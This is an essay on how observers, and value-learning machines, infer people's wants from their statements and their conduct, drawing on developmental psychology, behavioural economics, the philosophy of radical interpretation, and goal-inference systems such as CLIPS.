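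Three-year-olds may also find it hard to hold back a response that a confident statement has prompted. This would explain Eskritt and Lee's finding that younger children do better in studies that make expressions more noticeable or demand less of the child. This explanation fits less well with the arrow, which also prompted the wrong response at first, and with Ma and Ganea's finding that children stopped deferring after one bad experience, since self-control doesn't improve that fast. But children don't always learn this quickly. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) cite work in which three-year-olds still followed an adult after she had misinformed them eight times.

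Three-year-olds can understand that a claim is false. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, they heard that a puppet was mistaken about which of two boxes held an object, and correctly inferred that it was in the other one. Yet the same children answered standard false-belief tests correctly only 22% of the time. They seem to lack the readiness to suspect that a statement is false when nobody has warned them.

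Children would gain some of that suspicion by learning why people deceive. Freire, Eskritt and Lee (2004), in *Are Eyes Windows to a Deceiver's Soul?*, showed children an actor who hid a toy under one of three cups, then claimed not to know where it was while looking at the correct cup. Four- and five-year-olds used the actor's gaze to find the toy, but three-year-olds did not. To see through Kathy's politeness, a child may also need to understand that Kathy wants Suzy to believe something. Children usually don't pass tests of such reasoning until about age six, which could explain why so many who judged Kathy correctly couldn't say why she had lied.

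These explanations can all be partly true, and under each of them children go through a period of accepting much of what adults tell them. Children may be just as trusting when adults explain why other people do things, since such explanations are even harder for a child to check than the location of a hidden toy. But these experiments tested only whether children trust claims about toys and blocks.

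## How do adults weigh a stated intention against contrary conduct?

Suppose Tom tells his sister in January that he will save $200 a month. By April he has saved nothing and bought a camera. School-age children tend to predict behavior from what people do, so they might expect him to keep spending. An adult can think of several reasons he didn't save, which lead to different conclusions about what he wants.

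| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| He was lying | He wanted his sister's approval, and told a friend that he had no such plan |
| He changed his mind | He can say when and why, and has no regrets |
| His will was weak | He regrets the camera, and saves when the money leaves his account before he sees it |
| Something got in the way | His old camera broke and he needs one for work |
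| He made a mistake | He thinks he has been saving, and fixes the problem once he sees his balance |
| He didn't know himself | He sincerely makes the same plan every January, and his sister could have predicted the result |

If Tom was lying, his words are no guide to what he wanted in January. If he changed his mind, they were true then but are out of date. If he was weak-willed, hindered or mistaken, they may still be a better guide to what he wants than the camera is. If he knew himself poorly, his words are harder to interpret, because he may have wanted to save but misjudged how he would act, or he may only have believed he wanted to save.

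In philosophy, *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* similarly distinguishes hypocrisy from weakness of will, changes of mind and culpable ignorance, all of which can lead people to act against values they express.

A mistake is more plausible than it sounds. In the experiments in *Mistaking an Intention for a Behavior*, people sometimes reported having done things they had only intended to do, especially when intending and doing involved similar movements and thoughts. Tom could have filled in the form for a monthly transfer and never submitted it. Poor self-knowledge is also common. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) say in *On the psychology of self-prediction* that people predicting their own behavior give too much weight to their current intentions and too little to obstacles and competing demands.

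Tom's sister could ask him what happened, but he may blame an obstacle even if it wasn't the real cause. According to *Attributions of Responsibility and Blame for Procrastination Behavior*, people tend to credit themselves when things go well and blame circumstances when they don't.

### How often do people do what they intend?

The more often sincere people fail to follow through, the less the camera should count against Tom's sincerity. McDermott (2016) cites a 2002 review in which the average correlation between intention and behavior was .53, so intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behavior. If half of all people intend to save and half do save, a correlation of .53 means that 76.5% of those who intend to save do so, as do 23.5% of those who don't intend to. An observer who was 90% sure that Tom was sincere should then be about 73% sure after he fails to save.

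This calculation treats the three months as one test. Counting each month separately would lower the observer's confidence to about 21%. But the three failures probably have a common cause, such as a transfer that Tom never set up, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence against him. The correlation comes from studies that asked people what they intended. Some people who didn't follow through may never have meant what they said, in which case sincere people follow through more often than these figures suggest.

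A correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behavior, because people who intend to save may already be in the habit of saving. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behavior by only 0.36. The average treated person ranked above about 75% of the control group on intention but only about 64% on behavior. Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions control behavior less than the earlier correlations suggested. The correlation is still more useful for judging Tom's sincerity, because his sister needs to know how often intention and conduct go together, whatever the reason.

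These averages cover many kinds of behavior, and intentions to save may be harder to carry out than most. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

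Suppose that 5% of people who sincerely plan to save more do so, compared with 1% of people who say they plan to but don't mean it. An observer who is 90% sure that someone is sincere should still be almost 90% sure after he fails, because nearly everyone fails, whether sincere or not. If he succeeds, she should be about 98% sure.

### What do observers think of people who don't practice what they preach?

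The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich argue that people give themselves more credit for good intentions than they give others. This is partly reasonable, since Tom may remember meaning what he said, while his sister has only his word for it. But if people give their intentions too much weight even when predicting their own behavior, as Poon and colleagues say, Tom is probably giving himself too much credit.

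Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in four studies of good deeds done in public, with 2,511 participants. In three of the studies, some participants predicted how they would be judged for such a deed, and other participants judged someone else who did it. The first study found no difference between how morally good people expected to seem and how morally good they considered someone else. In the next two, people expected to be seen as more principled than they considered someone else who did the same thing.

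In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jillian Jordan and colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely suggests that they behave well themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters who might have taken drugs to run faster, cheated on a chemistry exam, missed a deadline on a team project or been unfaithful. In some versions the character condemned the behavior in conversation, and in some the reader learned how the character had behaved.

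Readers thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only when they didn't know what the character had done. This comes close to comparing words and deeds directly. Readers took the condemnation as evidence of the character's conduct, and it stopped improving their opinion once they had better evidence.

In the second study, condemning a bad act improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that." In the third, readers thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after saying they didn't do it.

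Jordan's fourth study, the most relevant to Tom, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted they sometimes did it. Readers judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. Honest hypocrites still act against their stated values, so if readers disliked inconsistency itself, or weak will, the admission should not have helped so much. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious offense did not help. If Tom had told his sister that people ought to save and that he was hopeless at it, she would have had little reason to feel deceived in April.

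These readers rated how trustworthy and likable the characters were, and how likely they were to commit the offense. Those ratings don't show what the readers thought the characters really valued. A reader could rate the runner who took drugs as untrustworthy whether they thought he sincerely believed in fair competition but gave in to pressure, or had never cared about it.

Adults don't always favor people whose conduct matches their words, either. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants, some of whom judged people who said that lying is sometimes okay and acted accordingly. The paper concludes that people who take this flexible position can be judged more harshly than hypocrites. Observers may treat a strict statement as evidence of good values even when the speaker falls short of it, or may want people to uphold the rule in public.

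Observers also question the motives behind good deeds. *Virtue Discounting* found that people judge someone as less virtuous when a good deed is public, apparently because they suspect that the person wants a better reputation. When the researchers stated the motive, whether the deed was public no longer affected these judgments.

### Promises with money at stake

Economists study promises in games where players can earn more by breaking them. In the game used in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), player A could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing. Or B could cooperate by taking $10 and rolling a die, and A would get $12 unless the die came up 1. If A got nothing, A never learned whether B had taken the $14 or the die had come up 1.

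In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. If both players cared only about money, messages would make no difference, because a B who planned to take the $14 would promise to cooperate as readily as anyone else. In a second version, each player got $7 if A ended the game, which made trusting B less attractive.

| | A trusted B | B cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| $5 version, no messages | 56% | 44% |
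| $5 version, B could write | 74% | 67% |
| $7 version, no messages | 23% | 25% |
| $7 version, B could write | 47% | 49% |
| B promised to cooperate (both versions) | 79% | 79% |
| B could write but did not promise (both versions) | 37% | 33% |

The players who relied on promises were right to do so. In the $7 version, trusting a B who had promised earned A $8.33 on average, compared with $1.60 for trusting a B who had not. Letting A write to B instead did not make B more cooperative.

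Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result with a model in which B feels guilty in proportion to how much A expected to receive. In the model, τ is B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B cooperating, and γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. Taking the $14 is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B, so B cooperates when γτ is greater than 0.4. If B thinks A is 50% confident that B will cooperate, B does so only if γ is above 0.8, but if a promise raises that estimate to 80%, a γ above 0.5 is enough.

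*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because of what others expect or because they gave their word. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most promised to cooperate. The computer then picked one student in each pair to decide whether to cooperate, with money at stake, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. Those deciders could read the new partner's earlier chat and see whether someone else had promised that partner cooperation. The partners didn't know about the switch, so a promise gave them the same reason to expect cooperation whether or not they had been switched.

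Students who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time when they kept the same partner, but 54% of the time when they were switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else. They thought these new partners expected nearly as much cooperation, so people seem to care about keeping their own word, beyond any wish to avoid disappointing others.

After the switch, when the new partner had received a promise from someone else, students who had made a promise themselves cooperated no more often than those who hadn't (54% in both cases). This also helps rule out the idea that promises merely identify trustworthy people, because in that case students who had promised should have cooperated more with new partners too.

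Ismayilov varied whether B's message reached A. When the message wasn't delivered, 39% of Bs who had written a promise were trustworthy, compared with 11% of Bs who had written something else. When it was delivered, the figures were 59% and 45%. Ismayilov takes the difference among Bs with undelivered messages as support for Vanberg's explanation, because an undelivered promise can't have raised anyone's hopes. In this experiment, however, more trustworthy people might have been more likely to write promises.

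A promise can be good evidence of what someone will do without showing what he wanted beforehand. A student who keeps his word may have wanted the €14 as much as anyone. If Tom had promised his sister he would save and then saved, she would have learned that he keeps promises to her, but not necessarily that he cares about having savings.

### When do words deserve more weight?

A ready-made promise that anyone can send without thought may commit the sender to less than one he has written himself. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment with a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results, which makes it less likely that people keep promises to impress the experimenters.

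An observer learns little from a statement the speaker would probably have made anyway, as with the father's smile over his broccoli. Suppose Tom's sister has offered him a loan if he starts saving. He might then tell her he will save with probability 0.95 if he means it and 0.80 if he doesn't. If she was 50% sure that he intended to save, hearing this should make her only 54% sure. If he has nothing to gain by mentioning the plan to a stranger on a train, he might do so with probability 0.30 if he means it and 0.03 if he doesn't. A stranger who also started at 50% should end up 91% sure.

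Making a false statement costly has a similar effect. Beshears and colleagues mention a business that lets people sign contracts under which they lose money if they don't do what they planned. Tom probably wouldn't risk $500 this way unless he meant to save. But the contract also gives him a new reason to save, so if he does, his sister can't tell whether he would have saved without it.

A speaker's record matters too, but the relevant record depends on whether the listener is predicting what he will do or judging whether he is truthful about what he wants. If Tom has carried out two of his last ten plans, his sister should doubt that he will carry out the next one. He can still be a reliable source about his own wishes, and to judge that, she could look at whether he was pleased when he got things he had said he wanted.

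### Choices can mislead too

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. Tom gave up several hundred dollars for the camera, but he gave up nothing by telling his sister that he would save. Under the theory of revealed preference, economists infer what people want from what they choose, given what they can afford. Beshears and colleagues say that economists usually also assume that these revealed preferences match people's true interests, which they call normative preferences.

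They reply that choices can misstate what people want, and their best evidence comes from retirement plans. At four companies that changed how employees joined the plan, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled six months after being hired if they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Changing the default is unlikely to have made so many more employees want to save.

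This evidence doesn't show which default brought employees closer to what they wanted, because inertia could have kept people in the plan as well as out of it. When another company required new employees to choose whether to enroll, enrollment was between the levels under the two defaults, slightly closer to that under automatic enrollment. This suggests that many people who fail to sign up would choose to save if they had to decide.

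Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which choices are most likely to mislead about what people want: people accept a default, the decision is complicated, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. New credit card holders, for example, pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, though they probably don't want to pay late. Some choices also rest on false beliefs. Workers who put their retirement savings into their employer's stock may be trying to avoid risk, since workers in surveys, on average, rate it as less risky than a diversified fund.

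People can sincerely state an intention and later act against it because the cost has become immediate. Suppose saving costs Tom 4 units of enjoyment at the time and brings him 6 later, and that he gives future costs and benefits half the weight of present ones. In January, both the cost and the benefit of saving in April are in the future, so the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to him, and he means it when he says he will save. In April the cost is immediate, so saving is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and he buys the camera even though he has learned nothing new.

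Both of Tom's preferences are real, and Beshears and colleagues say that deciding which one represents his interests requires a further normative assumption. They don't take self-reports at face value, since people sometimes say things to make an impression. But people also choose things for that reason, and it would be strange to work out what someone wants without considering what he says about it. They add that an economist can ask people about their preferences when there is no choice to observe, such as four hours before dinner.

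They advise comparing several kinds of evidence, including what people say, what they choose when they have to decide, and what experienced or well-informed people choose. They think governments should offer advice only when these tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. Tom's stated wish to save would carry more weight if he also chose to save when a form required him to decide, and if people who had managed their own money for years did the same.

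## Does speech escape the impossibility result, or is it only more behavior?

Economists who doubt that choices always show what people want would also like to consider what people say. But speaking is also something people do. If Ana has cake on her tray but tells a colleague that she would rather eat fruit, he has to explain both the cake and the remark. If speech is only more behavior, the impossibility result should cover it.

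### The theorem with speech included

Armstrong and Mindermann never discuss speech separately, but their setup can include it. A policy gives an action for every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, such as a colleague's question, and an action can be an answer. Ana's policy then covers what she would say to anyone who asked, as well as what she would eat. The proof still works, because a planner that ignores the reward function it is given can produce answers as well as food choices. Even someone who knew every answer Ana would give couldn't rule out any reward function.

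The odd explanations also carry over to speech. Ana may want to take cake and want to say that she would rather have fruit, and do both as she intends. She may want to do neither and get both wrong, or she may want nothing and eat and talk from habit. The first of these isn't strange, since many people like cake and also like others to think they eat well.

Her remark does rule out the possibility that Ana wants cake and always announces what she wants. But other combinations of a want and a way of acting on it also lead from wanting cake to the same remark. In the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares such explanations to general relativity and a rival theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations require. A physicist can ignore the angels because they don't change any predictions, but a colleague buying Ana's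 lunch has to choose between fruit and cake, and the explanations of her remark disagree about which she wants.

### After Ana speaks

Suppose the colleague is 50% sure that Ana wants fruit, and watching her lunches has not changed that. Then she says she would rather eat fruit. If he thinks she would say this with probability 0.6 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, his confidence rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. If he thinks she would say it with probability 0.6 either way, perhaps because everyone in the canteen talks like that, his confidence stays at 0.5. If he thinks she usually says the opposite of what she wants, so that the probabilities are 0.1 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, his confidence drops to about 0.14.

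Ana's words and lunches are the same in all three cases. Only the colleague's assumption about how she speaks is different, and it decides whether her remark counts for fruit, for cake or for nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann express the general point in a formula:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

To calculate how likely a policy π is given a reward function R, an observer sums over all planners p, and so must first assign each planner a probability. When the policy includes speech, the planner includes the person's habits as a speaker.

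The colleague can't learn those habits from listening alone. He could count how often Ana makes the remark and find that she makes it at 60% of lunches, but he needs separate rates for when she wants fruit and when she wants cake, and his notes don't record what she wanted. Listening to other people won't help unless he knows what they want. Researchers can partly get around this by assigning goals, but they still have to assume that people want the reward. Few would dispute that assumption, but people may also describe an assigned goal more accurately than they describe their own tastes.

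### Taking people at their word

Shortly before the paper appeared, Armstrong considered whether people's statements could supply the missing normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says he is happy or unhappy with the gift. Armstrong treats the two statements as acts with no built-in meaning and describes the person's preferences with four numbers. The first, α, is how much more he wants the sword than the iPhone. The second, β, is how much more he wants to say "happy" than "unhappy" whichever gift he gets. To β, Armstrong adds γ if the person gets the sword and δ if he gets the iPhone.

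Suppose he says he is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If he is fully rational, β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ at most zero. If he always does the worst thing available, both inequalities reverse. Neither case constrains α, because the gift was random. As far as his behavior shows, he may hate swords and enjoy saying that he likes them.

Armstrong then assumes that expressions of regret reveal what people want. Now α can't be negative, so the person doesn't prefer the iPhone. He still might not be rational, since he could want the sword, want to lie about it, and botch the lie. Armstrong therefore lets the person influence which gift he gets. If he keeps trying for the sword and keeps saying he is glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that he is rational in both his actions and his speech. An observer can't identify what people want using Occam's razor alone,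 but it becomes useful once the observer trusts some of what they say.

It is hard to know when to trust what a person says. His comments about an iPhone, for example, may just be politeness toward a beloved but formal relative who has just given it to him. Any rule for when to believe him would have to be complicated, so simplicity would no longer favor one explanation so clearly.

In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong considers whether we could learn people's values by asking about them, and by asking which answers to believe. People lie and have biases, so researchers might train a program on a database of labeled lies. But the labels would also be human statements, made either by the people who may have been lying or by others with their own biases. Armstrong thinks a procedure built on a great many statements, and on statements about those statements,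 would be somewhat useful as a definition of human values but would probably fail terribly in unusual cases.

### What a cake on a tray can't tell anyone

Still, speech is more useful than a longer record of Ana's lunches. The theorem assumes that the observer knows her whole policy, which no real observer does. Her colleague sees little more than her choices between cake and fruit. In a few sentences she can tell him that she would like to learn the cello or leave her flat to her niece, though he may never see her get the chance. She can also tell him that she wants things she can't bring about, such as good weather for a friend's wedding. People probably learn most of what they know about each other's larger goals through speech. It makes up for a shortage of evidence, which is a different problem from underdetermination and a more common one.

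A speaker can also describe their other behavior as a mistake. In his post, Armstrong distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own decision, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?" If Ana tells her colleague that she regrets the outcome, he learns something about her reward function, whereas regret about how she decided tells him something about her planner. He could never separate the two using a record of her behavior without speech.

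People can also say what should count as a mistake. Most people agree that anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias. Armstrong suggests a variation in which buyers pay more when the seller compliments them than when the seller insults them, and the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call that perfectly rational. In both cases, something other than the goods changes what people pay. The cases differ in whether people think it matters to the buyer, which a list of prices doesn't record.

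All of this still depends on trusting the speaker. But Ana doesn't decide alone what her words mean, so her colleague has something to check. If she called cake "fruit", people would bring her the wrong plate. Stokhof argues in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* that even someone who always lies eventually gives herself away, because what people say is tied to what they do, and they can't control everything they do. Only a liar who completely separated her words from her other behavior would never be found out.

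Shared words are less help against an explanation that reverses everyone at once, where Ana and all her colleagues want the opposite of what they seem to want and all fail in the same way when they act or speak. Their words and actions would be perfectly consistent with each other. An observer needs some principle about how to interpret people in general to reject this explanation.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

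Philosophers of language have looked for such a principle. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who has to work out an unknown language using only the speaker's behavior and surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine concluded no translation is uniquely correct. If the speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word could refer to a rabbit or to an attached part of one, and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage in which Quine says that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has an answer only if people's dispositions to speak would settle it, so there is no further fact for the translator to find.

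This doubt mostly doesn't matter at lunch, because the same bowl will satisfy Ana whether her word "fruit" refers to whole fruits or to attached parts of them.

Davidson (1974) discusses a problem closer to hers in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Suppose an interpreter knows only that a speaker holds a certain sentence true. To work out what she means by it, he needs to know what she believes, and vice versa. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, a similar kind of sailing boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

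Belief and meaning together produce speech, just as a reward function and a planner together produce behavior, and in both cases the observer sees only the product. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, quote Davidson's solution, a method "for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Inverse planning does much the same when it fixes the planner to find the goal. Davidson fixes belief through the principle of charity. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, judged by his own beliefs, and translates her sentences accordingly, allowing for errors he can explain.

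Davidson regards charity as a condition of interpretation, not a kindness or a guess. Until the interpreter has matched most of the speaker's sentences with sentences of his own, he cannot say that she is mistaken about anything. Davidson therefore calls it meaningless to suggest that charity could lead to massive error. If he is right, an account that reverses everyone's beliefs is not a rival to the ordinary one, because it doesn't interpret anybody. A skeptic can answer that we may have to assume charity to understand people even if the assumption is false of them. And someone who only wants to predict what Ana will do doesn't have to interpret her.

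Charity is the assumption that people are right about most things, so Ana could still be wrong, or insincere, about fruit. In this essay, Davidson applies it mainly to beliefs, though he says that a fuller theory would include attitudes such as wishing a sentence true. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, counts the sentences that a speaker prefers true among Davidson's evidence.

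### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives wants a larger part. Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to his particles, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. This is more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows, since that observer has only Karl's behavior. Even so, Lewis needs six principles to get from the physical facts to the mind. Three of them matter most here:

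- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to by our lights, allowing for differences in his evidence and upbringing. He may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other.

Lewis's preferred method at first treats speech like any other behavior. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of everything Karl does, including the noises he makes, and only then works out what the noises mean. Lewis objects that Davidson's approach relies too heavily on what people say and neglects what the rest of their behavior shows about their beliefs. Lewis therefore sides with those who think speech is only more behavior, but he expects his principles of interpretation to narrow down the possible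 explanations.

Charity and rationalization do exclude the odd interpretations. Rationalization rules out interpreting a woman as always picking the worst action. It does not rule out interpreting her as wanting exactly whatever she happens to do, since those desires would give her a reason for everything. To exclude that interpretation, the interpreter needs charity about what people want. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* makes the related criticism that in some cases anything Karl, the person being interpreted, did would confirm both principles, so they would add nothing of substance to the interpretation.

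Lewis takes the principles from common sense and holds that they implicitly define what a belief or a desire is. A state that mostly violated them wouldn't count as a desire. Armstrong's post on regret similarly treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function rather than as a means of discovering it. This replaces a question about hidden facts with one about what people mean by "want". That works well if everyone means the same thing, but if Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, the two groups' common sense might attribute different wants to the same person.

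Lewis ends with a credo. If anyone proves that two different interpretations of Karl's beliefs, desires and sentences both perfectly satisfy all the principles found so far, he says, this will show only that philosophers haven't found all the principles yet. The credo doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns what happens without such principles. But it isn't an argument, because anyone who accepts it can dismiss any counterexample in advance.

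It also doesn't cover Ana's case. Lewis admits that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several may fit about equally well, and suggests "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as an example. Ana's case looks like a milder one. Her remark about fruit counts against truthfulness if she wants cake, and most of her lunches count against rationalization if she wants fruit. The principles give no way to weigh these failures against each other, so they may not settle the kind of case that matters most to someone trying to tell whether a person wanted what she chose or had a lapse.

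In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis suggests that an interpreter should read Karl by the scheme that works best for people in general, not just for Karl. Engineers read a faulty calculator's memory in a similar way, using the scheme that works best for all calculators of that model. The calculator can therefore have a number stored in memory even if the number no longer affects its calculations in the usual way. Likewise, if Ana's state usually leads people to choose fruit, it could count as wanting fruit even though it seldom leads her to choose it. That might settle her case, but only for someone who could look inside her head and compare it with other people's. Where several schemes work equally well but disagree, Lewis says that a person's wants are indeterminate to that extent.

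### Does Ana know what she wants?

Looking inside an agent can also help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. In their appendix, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is acting confident. Alice keeps playing. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code to find out which calculation she had made.

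Ana can't show anyone her code. But if some process in her brain tracks what she wants and produces her remark about fruit, then the remark is an introspective report, and her colleague has a reason to trust it that he couldn't get from watching her choices. The theorem doesn't establish whether people have this kind of access to their own wants.

Lewis faces the same question. One of his six principles says that people's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say. He thinks there should be a similar principle for desires, but doesn't see how to state it. Ana's remark suggests why this is hard. If she is sincere, it shows that she believes she would rather eat fruit. To infer what she wants from that belief, her colleague also has to assume that she is right about herself.

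Suppose Ana makes the remark with probability 0.6 if she believes she wants fruit and 0.1 if she believes she wants cake. The table shows how confident a colleague who started at 50% should be after hearing the remark.

| How often Ana is right about what she wants | Chance of the remark if she wants fruit | Chance of the remark if she wants cake | Colleague's confidence that she wants fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
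| Always | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 90% of the time | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Half the time | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The experiment in which people learned about their partners by asking them scored predictions against the partners' own answers, so it doesn't show which row is realistic. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can simply use people's assessments of themselves. They cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An account based on what Ana says about herself would therefore also reflect how she was asked.

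The best-known doubts about self-knowledge come from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behavior with the same everyday theories an outsider would use. If so, a person and her observers can agree about why she did something without providing two independent pieces of evidence.

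Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that this test is unfair, because the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper knew only about her own choice. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. They deny only that people can observe what causes them. The stocking study casts doubt only on statements that explain an action, such as "I took the cake because I was tired", and not on statements that report a want, such as "I would rather eat fruit".

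Choice blindness experiments cast more doubt on people's reports of what they want. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. The researchers had secretly switched the samples. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Many explained why they liked a jam or tea they had just turned down.

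This doesn't show that the shoppers had been wrong about which jam they liked. Someone who likes both can forget which she picked and find something good in either, and little depended on the choice. Attention to a choice also helps people report it accurately. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment that used photographs of faces. When an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen, the participants noticed 80% of the switches. The interview may only have helped them remember the choice, but that would still make their reports more reliable. The results suggest that Ana's colleague should trust her more about a wish she has held for years and thought about than about which of two unfamiliar desserts she prefers.

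He also doesn't need a full explanation from her. To decide what to bring her for lunch, he only has to know that she would rather have fruit, not why she takes the cake. If he wants to help her stop, he needs to know the cause. Her word is weaker evidence about that, but he can test what she says. If she blames tiredness, he can see whether she takes less cake after a holiday. He has no similar test of whether she would rather eat fruit.

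## How can a machine learn goals from instructions and conduct together?

A value learner is a machine that tries to find out what people want in order to act on it. One that buys Ana's lunch would have the same evidence as her colleague: what she has eaten and what she has said. It can treat the lunches and the remark as choices made by one person with one goal. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal, actions) × P(goal)

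This is the inverse planning formula with one more term, P(words | goal, actions), the probability that someone who has this goal and has acted this way would say these words. The term includes the actions because people fit their words to what they are doing. A man carrying a sofa toward a door may say only "Can you get that?", because anyone watching can see which door he means.

### Every signal as a choice

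Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this idea to almost anything a person does that a robot could learn from. The robot has to know what else the person could have chosen, and what each option would have led the robot to do. It then assumes that people tend to choose the option with the better result:

P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of what the choice leads to)

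As in inverse planning, β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone switches off a robot that is rolling toward a vase when they could have let it roll on, the robot can infer that stopping was better. An instruction is also a choice, made among the sentences the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. In this kind of reasoning, called pragmatic inference, the listener works out what a speaker means from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker chose those words to inform.

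Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. This can give a badly wrong answer for Ana. Suppose the learner assumes she takes what she wants 80% of the time and otherwise slips at random. Her choices of eight cakes and two fruits then favor cake by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If she is six times as likely to say she would rather eat fruit when it is true as when it is false, her remark reduces the odds only to about 683 to 1.

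The same remark made Ana's colleague 86% sure that she wants fruit, because he had allowed for the possibility that she chose on impulse and her lunches had left him undecided. The learner went wrong by treating each lunch as independent evidence when one weakness could explain them all.

### Three red keys

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues built a system called CLIPS that infers goals from words and actions together (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024). They tested it in a computer game in which a player crosses a grid to reach one of four colored gems. Locked doors block the way, and each opens with a key of the same color. A robot can fetch keys and unlock doors, but it has to infer which gem the player wants.

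CLIPS assumes that the player behaves as follows:

1. She picks a gem and plans how she and the robot can reach it together at the lowest cost.
2. She follows her part of the plan, with some errors. CLIPS doesn't know how careful she is, so it considers 33 values of β.
3. She may speak at any point. If she does, she looks ahead in her plan, picks up to three important steps, such as fetching a key, and puts them into a sentence. A large language model, a program trained on text, estimates how likely she would be to phrase those steps that way.

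For each gem, CLIPS multiplies the probability of the player's moves by the probability of her sentence. In one problem, she asks for a red key although there are three red keys. CLIPS infers that she is heading for the yellow gem and fetches the red key she needs to reach it. The table illustrates this kind of inference with made-up numbers, where players going for the yellow or blue gem often need a red key and the others seldom do.

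| Gem | Chance of her moves | Chance of her request | Confidence from moves alone | Confidence from request alone | Confidence from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.60 | 0.30 | 46% | 47% | 81% |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Red | 0.50 | 0.02 | 38% | 3% | 5% |
| Green | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8% | 3% | 1% |

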